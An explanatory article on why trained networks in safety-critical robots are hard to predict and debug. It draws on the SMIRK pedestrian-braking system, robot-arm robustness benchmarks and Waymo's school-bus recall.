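# Predicting and Debugging Deep Learning in Safety-Critical Robots

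## How does a learned robot differ from a programmed one?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. It is safety-critical if a wrong action can injure or kill someone, as with a driverless taxi, a surgical arm or a car that brakes by itself. For decades, engineers hand-wrote the rules for choosing actions. Deep learning replaces some of those rules with a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by working through examples, and the result is a trained network. A learned system is the whole machine, including its sensors, motors, ordinary code and one or more trained networks that make important decisions.

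Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, distinguish programmed from learned components by where their behaviour comes from. A programmed component is code in a programming language, even if another program generated that code, while a learned component is a trained model. Both run as software on ordinary computers.

### Braking for a pedestrian, by rule

Programmed systems start from a written requirement. The US road-safety regulator issued one in May 2024: NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) obliges the braking systems of new cars to detect and react to an imminent crash with a pedestrian. (The deadline is September 2029, though Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, reported in April 2026 that litigation and a government freeze had left carmakers unsure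 whether the rule would take effect.)

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a small braking system of this kind complete with code, data and tests. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. It must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and the team gave "imminent" a number: less than four seconds to impact at present speeds. Much simplified, the code comes to this:

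```
if closing_speed > 0:
    time_left = distance / closing_speed
    if time_left < 4 and is_pedestrian(image):
        brake()
```

A car at 70 km/h covers 19.4 metres a second. A tester can place a stationary object 70 metres ahead, calculate by hand that the car would reach it in 3.6 seconds, and check that the program then uses the camera. At 90 metres, the car would take 4.6 seconds and the program must do nothing. Another test covers an object that is moving away. A handful of such tests runs every line at least once against a known right answer, and when one fails, the faulty line is usually near the point of failure.

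The remaining function, `is_pedestrian`, takes a camera image of 752 by 480 pixels, about 361,000 coloured dots, and returns yes or no. Salay and colleagues suspected that there is no specification for recognising a pedestrian, because people grasp such categories partly through examples. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) offers the rule that an object eight feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian. A programmer can write rules like this to exclude some mistakes, but still has no rule for deciding which of the many objects under eight feet are pedestrians.

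### The same decision, by example

Borg and colleagues filled the gap with YOLOv5s, a freely available image-recognition network with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights. They made the training examples by scripting 4,928 short simulated scenes in which one of eight human figures crosses a road or walks along it. The simulator labelled each image with the figure's exact position.

Training is a loop. The program feeds in a small batch of images, eight at a time in SMIRK's case, and the network gives a score *p* between 0 and 1 for "there is a pedestrian here". A loss function then turns the error into a number. SMIRK's is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log *p* where there really is a pedestrian and −log(1 − *p*) where there is none. A score of 0.9 for a real pedestrian costs 0.11; a score of 0.1 costs 2.3. Next, calculus gives the slope of the loss for each of the 7.5 million weights,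 meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short step downhill:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The team went through the training images ten times, and no one told the program about legs or coats. The program still produced only a score, so the team had to choose a cut-off. They set it at 0.448 to keep false alarms within their limit on images held back from training.

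A network can do well on its training images by fitting their accidental details, so developers judge it on a test set of examples not used in training. SMIRK's team trained its network on three of the human figures and ran its own tests on two others. It kept three more, including the only child, for a final check on 208,884 images by engineers who had not built the network.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With a second network that rejects unfamiliar images |
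|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone exceeded the false-alarm limit. Adding the second network brought false alarms within the limit but raised misses more than tenfold, though these also stayed within bounds. By convention, a detection counts as correct if the overlap between the drawn box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. Some of the "false alarms" were therefore distant children with badly drawn boxes, for whom braking would have been right.

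Developers cannot check whether the detector is correct in the way they can check the four-second rule, because the detector has no specification. They can only ask whether it works well enough, on average, on some test data, which *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) describes as a shift from deductive to inductive reasoning. Neural networks also have no good equivalent of testing a program line by line. A variable in a program stands for something, such as a distance. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that single neurons have no such clear meaning, so tests that activate every neuron may reveal little about whether the network is safe.

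### Where a test score applies

Bensalem and colleagues also give the error rate an exact form:

error rate = Σ *P*(*x*) × (1 if the network is wrong on *x*, 0 if it is right)

The sum runs over every possible input *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs. The weights determine which inputs the network gets wrong, but *P* depends on the environment. A test score estimates the error rate only for the *P* that produced the test set. If the car moves somewhere with a different *P*, the error rate can rise even though the weights haven't changed. This kind of difference between the training data and the inputs the network receives in use is called a distribution shift.

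Developers limit the danger by fixing an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. SMIRK's domain is limited to a rural single-lane asphalt road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even inside the domain, use can differ from training. In the final check, the detector found 99.9% of the men but 93.9% of the children, a group absent from its training images. Nearly all the missed children stood more than 80 metres away, where a child is only a few pixels tall. Their small size in the image therefore probably explains more of the gap than their absence from the training images, but the test cannot separate the two effects.

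### Three designs for a whole machine

SMIRK makes one decision. A car that drives itself makes all of them, and designers divide the work in different ways.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the stages of the older approach, the modular pipeline. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. After a near miss with a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the list.

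Such a pipeline usually mixes learned and hand-written parts. Researchers counted 28 neural networks in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). Some of these networks feed others, and ordinary code discards invalid outputs and fills gaps. Apollo's planner is a hand-written hierarchy. *SafePlanner* (2026) reports that it has 14 scenes, such as an unprotected right turn at a traffic light, each with its own stages and tasks. The control module uses two classical formulas, the PID controller and the linear quadratic regulator, according to *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The weakness of this design is that errors pass from one module to the next, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the planner plans as if the road were empty.

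An end-to-end model is a single trained network, or a jointly trained chain of networks, that turns sensor data into a planned motion. Developers usually begin by training it to imitate good human drivers, using a loss that measures how far the model's output is from what the driver did. If the driver braked for a pedestrian, training adjusts the weights towards braking. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, often on rare and dangerous scenes in simulation. The model doesn't have to represent the presence of a pedestrian as an explicit yes or no at any point.

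Tesla switched from programmed to learned driving in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a single network that turns camera input into vehicle controls. The release note, as quoted in 42HOW's *End-to-End*, is narrower. It covers only driving on city streets, where the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code.

Some designs fall in between, and *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls them "modular end-to-end". The robotaxi company Waymo has one. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that trains as a whole but also outputs objects and road elements in a form that other software can check. Waymo openly opposes purely end-to-end designs. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures", and its vice-president Srikanth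 Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and a car has no refresh button. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy holds that its network can learn subtle value judgements from real driving, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Each company is recommending the design it sells, and neither company's statements are evidence about safety.

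Developers of robot arms have moved towards a third design, the vision-language-action model. They take a network that already handles web images and text and train it further to output movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the idea to RT-2, which expressed robot actions as pieces of text. At each step the model receives camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's own state (its joint positions, for example), and returns a chunk of the next several actions. Chunks are useful because many of these models compute only a few times a second, while the robot needs commands tens of times a second. Most of the recent models have 3 to 7 billion weights, several hundred times as many as SMIRK's detector. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) applies the design to cars. It takes camera images and outputs a written line of reasoning and a path of 64 points spaced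 a tenth of a second apart.

Learned robots still use ordinary code. In a robot arm, the model typically names positions for the gripper, and a conventional control system works out the joint movements, as *MANGO* (2026) explains. SMIRK has two trained networks, but plain Python does its radar arithmetic, its sanity checks (such as rejecting pedestrians detected in mid-air) and its brake commands. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end model beside a separate "classical safety stack". Waymo also has a separate layer that checks every proposed path, but that layer is partly AI, so safeguards are not always purely conventional code.

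### Four questions about a black box

People who call a neural network a black box tend to run four complaints together.

*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes a system's predictability from its reliability, since a failure can itself be predictable. For example, SMIRK's detector missed 16% of the pedestrians at the edge of the picture. Its developers can predict that it will miss about one in six such pedestrians in similar scenes, but not which ones.

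A learned robot's individual decisions are hard to explain. Suppose its detector gives a real pedestrian a score of 0.43, just under the cut-off. Engineers can inspect every weight, but the arithmetic does not explain the score in a way a person could use. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their networks' outputs come without explanations.

Even if a shadow lowered the score, the underlying fault could be too little training data, a wrong label, a dirty lens or the cut-off itself. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), seven of 19 interviewees said it was difficult to trace problems through a mixture of trained models and code, and one said that parts that work individually may behave strangely together.

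A learned robot can also be harder to repair without introducing new faults. An engineer who changes four seconds to five in the code above can work out which situations the change affects. Retraining can change all 7.5 million weights at once, and Salay and colleagues note that even retraining on the same data may produce a different network. Kästner's textbook describes an imaginary transcription company in which "every fixed problem surfaces three new ones".

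A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. Training on more examples may fix a mistake that nobody can explain, and even a perfect explanation of a past mistake does not predict future ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise treats predictability as related to, but distinct from, explainability, safety and control.

### Two meanings of "fault tolerance"

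Engineers use "fault tolerance" in two senses. The first is the tolerable failure rate, which is how often a machine may fail harmfully and still be acceptable for its job. A service that recommends films can be wrong far more often than a car can. The second is fault-tolerant design, which means building the machine so that the whole stays safe when a part breaks or gives a wrong answer. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest using two pedestrian recognisers with different training data, whose disagreement would signal a possible failure.

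SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system, combines a task that can tolerate some errors with a design that tolerates faults. Its team judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but has no chance to counteract unnecessary braking. The detector's error limits are consistent with that judgment, at 7% for misses and 0.1% for false alarms. The second network, which rejects unfamiliar images, adds a small amount of fault tolerance. It brought the system's false alarms back under the 0.1% limit without changing the limit itself.

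## Why is it hard to predict what a trained network will do?

A test score does not show which inputs a network will get wrong, or how often it will fail once conditions change. One reason is that the same training data can produce many different networks.

### Equal scores, different networks

Training begins with random weights and takes the examples in random order. Both are determined by a number called the seed, which developers usually pick arbitrarily. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that the choice of seed can matter a good deal. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that score about equally on held-out data but respond differently to other inputs. Similarly, the equation *x* + *y* = 10 has infinitely many solutions and gives no reason to prefer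 one over another.

The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of a set showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

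The size of the fault depended on the seed, so a developer who retrains a network and gets the same score can't conclude that the new network will behave like the old one outside the test. If unsuitable training data had been the only cause, all 50 copies should have failed in the same way, and a developer could have measured the fault once and allowed for it.

### Cues that only accompany the answer

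Some of these equally good networks get the right answer for the wrong reason. They rely on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being part of it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this problem.

Suppose that every pedestrian in a training set walks on a pavement, and that no other image has a pavement in it. A network that responds to paving then gets the same loss as one that responds to people, so gradient descent doesn't favor the second. It may even favor the first, because paving has a simpler texture. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes how networks tend to learn easy features when those are enough to get the answer right, and so can give the same object different labels in different surroundings. A test set from the same source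 contains the same coincidence, so the score stays high. Collecting more images from that source doesn't fix the problem. Medical networks have relied on surgeons' ink marks in the same way.

Shortcuts are easy to see in robot arms. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks for a single arm. LIBERO tests a robot on its training tasks, with the objects moved too slightly for a person to notice. In one task, the arm must put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the team swapped the bottle for alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

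Those are single demonstrations, but Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in *LIBERO-Plus*. When they gave a model called OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of LIBERO tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object. A developer who had tested the model only with reworded instructions would have thought it followed language well.

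D'Amour and colleagues report that networks differing only in their random seed can rely on different shortcuts, so a shortcut found in one network may not be the one another network uses.

### Small changes that flip an output

A slight change of light can change a network's decision about an input that scores near the cut-off, and a deliberately designed change can do so even when the score is far from it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2024) gives the example of a specially made patch that causes a network to miss a stop sign, so that the car may not stop.

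The arithmetic behind such patches is fairly simple. A camera image in the SMIRK braking system holds about 1.08 million numbers, three for each coloured dot. The network first computes a raw score *z*, and a fixed formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

For a small change to the image,

change in *z* ≈ Σ slope × change in that number

where each slope measures how fast *z* rises with one of the numbers. Suppose every slope has a size of 0.00001 per step of brightness, on a scale of 256 steps. If each number moves one step in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and *z* shifts by about 0.01. If each number moves one step in the direction that raises *z*, the effects add up to almost 11. That is enough to lift *p* from 0.005 to 0.995, and no one would see the difference in the picture. Real networks follow this sum only approximately, but it explains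 why a network can shrug off ordinary noise and still fail on a change of the same size that someone has calculated. Some developers try to prove that no change below a given size can flip an output.

In a robot, a small error can also grow, because each action changes what the camera receives next. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated tasks that need one skill with tasks that chain two to four. On the chained tasks, the best model's success rate was 21 percentage points lower, and its rate of hazardous contact rose from 19% to 32%. All the extra collisions happened in failed attempts. The paper attributes this to errors that accumulate until the robot is in positions unlike any in its training, where it neither finishes the task nor avoids obstacles.

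### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A detector's errors don't always come with low scores, which makes them harder to manage. Engineers call a score calibrated when it matches the true frequency, so that 90% of the images a detector scores at 0.9 contain a pedestrian. Training encourages calibration only on images like the training images, and the formula for *p* has no term for how familiar an input is. A raw score of 3 gives a *p* of 0.95. If a strange object happens to push the raw score to 6, *p* becomes 0.998, even if the object is not a pedestrian.

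D'Amour and colleagues compared the calibration of two networks that detect diabetic eye disease and differed only in the random seed used in the last stage of training. The two had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera used in training. On a fifth type, which was not used in training, their calibration differed markedly, so at most one of them could have been well calibrated there. The experiment shows that good calibration on familiar inputs need not carry over to unfamiliar ones, though it doesn't show that scores on unfamiliar inputs are always too high.

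A fixed list of labels adds to the problem. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many driving datasets. A detector without a scooter label would generally label the rider a pedestrian, though the rider moves much faster than someone on foot. The robot arm that closed its gripper on air had an even narrower set of outputs, since it could only produce movements.

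### The long tail of rare events

Testing for longer should reveal more of these failures, but the gain can be surprisingly small. Suppose that a car can meet 10,000 kinds of hazard, each of them once in a billion miles. Together they occur at a rate of

10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000

or once every 100,000 miles. A test of 10 million miles meets about 100 hazards, nearly all of different kinds. If engineers fix all 100, another 9,900 remain. The hazard rate has fallen by about 1%, to one in 101,000 miles, and the next 10 million miles will turn up about 99 more. The cars would have to drive roughly 690 million miles to meet even half of the kinds.

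Suppose instead that there are only ten kinds of hazard, each occurring once in a million miles. The total rate is still one in 100,000 miles, but each kind will occur about ten times in a 10-million-mile test, and fixing them all removes nearly all the danger. A developer therefore can't infer from an early failure rate how much work is left. Real roads probably have both common and rare hazards, in which case the first fixes help a lot and later ones help less and less.

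Abrecht and colleagues point out that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent mild one, yet standard training counts every example equally. An event that appears in only a few images therefore barely changes the network's weights. If developers have such images, they can correct for this by repeating them or counting them more heavily. Abrecht and colleagues also note that new kinds of events keep appearing, as happened with scooters.

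The calculation also assumes that fixing one hazard doesn't affect the other 9,999. That is roughly true of hand-written rules, but it may be too pessimistic for a network, which might learn something from 100 unusual hazards that helps it handle others it has never encountered. Researchers can test whether networks generalise in this way by training a robot under one set of conditions and then testing it under another.

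### Robot arms under changed conditions

Since 2025, researchers have run many such tests on vision-language-action models, mostly in simulation. LIBERO-Plus is the usual starting point. Fei and colleagues took the LIBERO tasks and changed one of seven things in each: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the noise in the image or the layout of the objects. Some changes are large, such as moving the camera to twice its original distance or swinging it 15 degrees or more around the scene. The benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks, and its official rules allow models to train only on the unaltered ones.

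The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports the success rates below, in percent. The company Physical Intelligence made the models π0 and π0.5. Qwen-RobotManip appears twice, without and with pretraining on about 38,100 hours of robot and human movements.

| What changed | π0 | π0.5 | Qwen-RobotManip, no pretraining | Qwen-RobotManip, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.4 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
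| Camera position | 13.8 | 78.4 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 73.6 | 44.9 | 75.5 |
| Wording | 58.8 | 80.8 | 88.1 | 85.6 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Background | 81.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 89.0 | 84.4 | 97.7 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| All altered tasks | 53.6 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 89.0 |

No one could have predicted the second row from the first. All four models do well on the unaltered tasks, but π0 almost stops working when the camera moves. Newer models avoid most of that loss. A version of Qwen-RobotManip that also receives its own recent actions as input reaches 91.4% overall.

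Changing the lighting harms a robot's performance much less than moving the camera. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because new lighting changes how a bowl looks, while a new viewpoint or a different arm pose changes how the image relates to the movement needed to reach it. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports the same ranking across several earlier studies.

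Wang and colleagues ran six released systems themselves. All six scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on standard LIBERO, a spread of 1.6 points. The spread was 14.6 points under the LIBERO-Plus changes other than wording, and 31.1 points on a separate set of reworded instructions. Xiaomi's system had the highest standard score but came fifth on the altered scenes. The team could fully reproduce the official set-up for only three of the systems, but the pattern also holds among those three. The systems differ in design and training data as well as by chance, so this comparison is looser than the one between 50 copies of ResNet-50. As with those copies, though, a buyer could not have used the standard scores to choose the system that would best handle such changes.

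LIBERO-PRO is a harder benchmark because it directly tests whether models rely on memorised positions. Zhou and colleagues moved objects to new places, set new goals in familiar scenes, restyled the objects and reworded the instructions. Models that had scored above 90% fell to zero or nearly zero when the objects moved or the goal changed. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded on 96% of tasks with restyled objects and 96% with reworded instructions, but on 21% with moved objects and under 1% with new goals.

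The last of those figures could be misleading. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that some test programs give the robot the old instruction but check for the new goal, in which case a score near zero reflects a flaw in the program, not the robot. But Fei and colleagues did change the instruction in their tomato sauce experiment, and the score was still near zero, so the weakness in models of that period seems real.

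Several 2026 systems have regained a good part of this ground:

- *RageVLA* reports 59% with moved objects.
- *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 45% across moved objects and new goals together, where π0.5 scored 11%.
- *ASPIRE* (2026), an agent built on the general-purpose language model Opus 4.6, reached 95% on new goals in one group of tasks and 45% in another. In the second group it succeeded in 88% of attempts to put a bowl on a plate and in none of its attempts to put the bowl on the stove.

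The reasoning model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, which works through a problem in text before it acts, does worse than π0.5 on familiar tasks but performs much more evenly across unfamiliar ones. It scored 57% with new goals, 58% with moved objects, 60% with restyled objects and 73% with reworded instructions. Its success rate on unaltered tasks works out at roughly 74%, so rewording the instructions barely lowered it. For someone who has to predict a robot's behaviour, the more even performance could be worth the lower success on familiar tasks.

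All these tests make their changes before the robot starts. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) made them during the task. It ran each of 8,000 cases twice with identical actions up to a certain moment, then made one of eight changes in only one of the runs, such as moving the target or shifting the camera. The changes lowered the success rates of all 14 models by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. π0.5 dropped from 79.7% to 65.7%, and its success rate also depended heavily on the details of the change, differing by 35.6 points between two versions of the camera shift.

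### Do larger models and more varied data make behaviour regular?

Larger networks with broader training can be less brittle, but they can still be unpredictable. D'Amour and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2020, when they tested both ResNet-50 and BiT, a larger network first trained on some 300 million images. BiT averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, against 19.7% for ResNet-50, and its copies disagreed about half as often on objects in unusual settings. But they still disagreed on about a quarter of those photographs, and their scores under reduced contrast varied more than those of the ResNet-50 copies.

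For robots, the two Qwen-RobotManip columns in the table give the cleanest comparison because they show the same design with and without pretraining. Pretraining added 31 points when the arm started in a new pose, 17 when the camera moved and 13 under image noise. It added two points or less with new lighting or backgrounds, because the underlying vision-language network could already handle those. With new wording, the pretrained version did slightly worse. Pretraining on broad robot data therefore helps most with changes in geometry, where the older models were weakest.

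A network's size is a weaker guide to its performance. Among the six systems that Wang and colleagues tested, the largest, with 12.4 billion weights, did worst on the altered scenes, and π0.5, with 3.6 billion, did best. The amount of training data isn't decisive either. *Flex-π* (2026) reports a LIBERO-Plus score close to that of the pretrained Qwen model after training on about one seventy-sixth as much data. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% without large-scale robot pretraining, though its method did not solve the problem of moved cameras or large rearrangements.

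Variety in the training data has a clearer effect, at least for the conditions that are varied. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 twice on 8,000 demonstrations of household tasks. After training on tidy scenes alone, it succeeded 71% of the time in tidy scenes and 24% in cluttered ones. After training on an even mix of tidy and cluttered scenes, the rates were 78% and 50%. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations and raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most of the gain came from tests with a moved camera, where success rose by 37 points, compared with only 9 for tests with a new starting pose.

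*RoboPRO* also has the best evidence for the optimists. Li and colleagues altered lighting, blurred the image, jittered it by up to five pixels and swapped in unfamiliar objects, and the success rates of three current models barely changed. Rewording the instructions lowered success rates by 6 to 8 points, and clutter lowered them by 9 to 13. The jitter was far milder than the camera moves in LIBERO-Plus, which probably explains why the two tests seem to give conflicting results for camera changes. Success rates can also hide unsafe behavior. In cluttered scenes, π0.5 completed 61% of tasks, but only 48% without knocking something or pressing hard on the furniture.

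Scores on these tests are becoming harder to interpret as they rise. *CogACT2* (2026) lists two models above 92% on LIBERO-Plus. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) excludes one of them, UniWAM, from its comparison because the model's developers had trained the tested version on LIBERO-Plus itself. A high score after such training may show that a robot can handle the seven kinds of change in the benchmark, but it is not evidence that the robot can handle other kinds.

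Known changes can also combine. When Fei and colleagues applied them to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, the success rates were consistently lower than they would have been if the effects were independent. For example, if noise alone leaves 80% of the successes and a moved camera alone leaves 60%, independent effects would leave 48% when combined. A developer who has tested 100 conditions one at a time still has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three to consider.

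## Why is a fault in a learned system hard to find and repair?

To debug an ordinary program, an engineer reproduces the failure, finds the code responsible, changes it and checks that everything else still works. Suppose a programmer had typed 0.4 instead of 4 as the time limit in SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system. The test with an object 3.6 seconds away would fail, and the engineer would soon find the wrong number because that test runs so few lines of code. Correcting it would change what the car does only when an impact is between 0.4 and 4 seconds away.

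In the earlier example, a pedestrian scores 0.43, just under the detector's cut-off. Engineers can still reproduce this failure easily, because the same image put through the same network gives the same score, or very nearly. But the part responsible is hard to find, because millions of weights contributed to the score and no engineer chose any of them, so there are no intended values to compare them with. The repair is also indirect. Engineers add training images, correct labels or change the loss, then train the network again and check the new score. If it rises to 0.6, they still have to find out what else the training changed.

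### Changing anything changes everything

A change to one input, dataset or component of a learned system alters the behaviour of others. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this entanglement and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

Even a model with two weights can have this problem. Suppose that a car estimates its distance from a pedestrian by combining two sensors:

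estimate = *a* × camera distance + *b* × radar distance

The camera and the radar are each typically off by 2 metres, independently of each other, so training gives each a weight of 0.5. The combined estimate is typically off by 1.4 metres. Engineers then install a better camera, with a typical error of 1 metre, and retrain the system. The camera's weight rises to 0.8 and the typical error of the combined estimate falls to 0.9 metres. The radar's weight falls to 0.2, although the radar has not changed. If fog now makes the camera overestimate a distance by 10 metres while the radar stays accurate, the combined estimate is 8 metres too long. Before the upgrade, the same camera error would have made it 5 metres too long, so the upgrade has made the car's estimates worse in fog even though it improved them on average.

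Repairing one component can also cause errors in another that was trained on its output. If a detector places every pedestrian a metre too close, a planner that learns from its output by imitating human drivers will learn to compensate. If engineers then correct the detector without retraining the planner, the planner will brake a metre late. Sculley and colleagues warned about chains of models in which each learns to correct the one before, because improving any single model can then make the whole system worse.

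Average scores hide these regressions. When a new network replaces an old one,

change in accuracy = share of cases newly right − share of cases newly wrong

An update that raises accuracy from 95% to 96% may have fixed 1% of cases and broken none, or fixed 4% and broken 3%. Yan, Xiong and colleagues called the newly wrong cases negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). They added a term to the loss that keeps the new network close to the old one on examples the old one got right. This reduced the flips but did not eliminate them.

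Retraining can change which cases a network gets right, even if the data stay the same. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks trained with different random seeds disagreed on an average of 16% of ordinary photographs. If both networks are equally accurate, replacing one with the other fixes as many cases as it breaks, so the replacement could break up to 8% of cases without changing the test score.

### How a better prediction method made cars pass school buses

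Waymo's robotaxis had a regression of this kind in the autumn of 2025. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. Waymo gave its account of what went wrong in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software already had a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and it deployed the update broadly in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car past the school bus's flashing lights.

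In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, but its engineers identified the underlying behaviour only in October, while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule. It installed the fix in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

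Each component could have passed its own tests. The priority feature had worked without this problem before August, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average. Waymo did not state which of the two, if either, is a trained network, and it left the form's cause field blank. The case is good evidence that components of a learned system can interact badly, but it may not involve a fault in any network's weights.

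In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman asked whether the behaviour was old or new. Koopman argued that if it was new, the miles driven by earlier software had not predicted how safe the later software would be around school buses. According to Waymo, it was new. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to the regulator NHTSA, and the release that caused the problem came a month later.

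### The same symptom with another cause

The November fix stopped the software from putting the priority feature ahead of waiting for the bus. Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, but a delayed update can't explain the violations the district recorded on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. By then the district had counted 24 violations that school year, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

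The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes the January incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction while children were boarding, and it was the first vehicle to stop. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere advises the car but does not drive it. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, and there was no crash.

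In September, the software wrongly determined that the car was blocking a priority vehicle, whereas in January it received a wrong answer from a human agent. A bystander would have seen much the same thing both times, because each car slowed or stopped for a bus and then passed it. A rule that keeps the car stopped for a bus with active signals doesn't help if an agent has just told the car that the signals are off. The agent's mistake also doesn't explain why the car needed an answer from the agent. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

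This makes a count of passed buses hard to interpret. A fix can remove one cause while another keeps the count high. The count can also fall for reasons unrelated to the fix, such as school holidays.

Waymo also sought new data. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the company tested its software on Austin's school buses in December 2025. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (Koopman) quotes a company statement about working with the district to collect data on various light patterns. This suggests that Waymo saw recognizing the signals as part of the problem, though the company has not said how it used the data. The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo declined.

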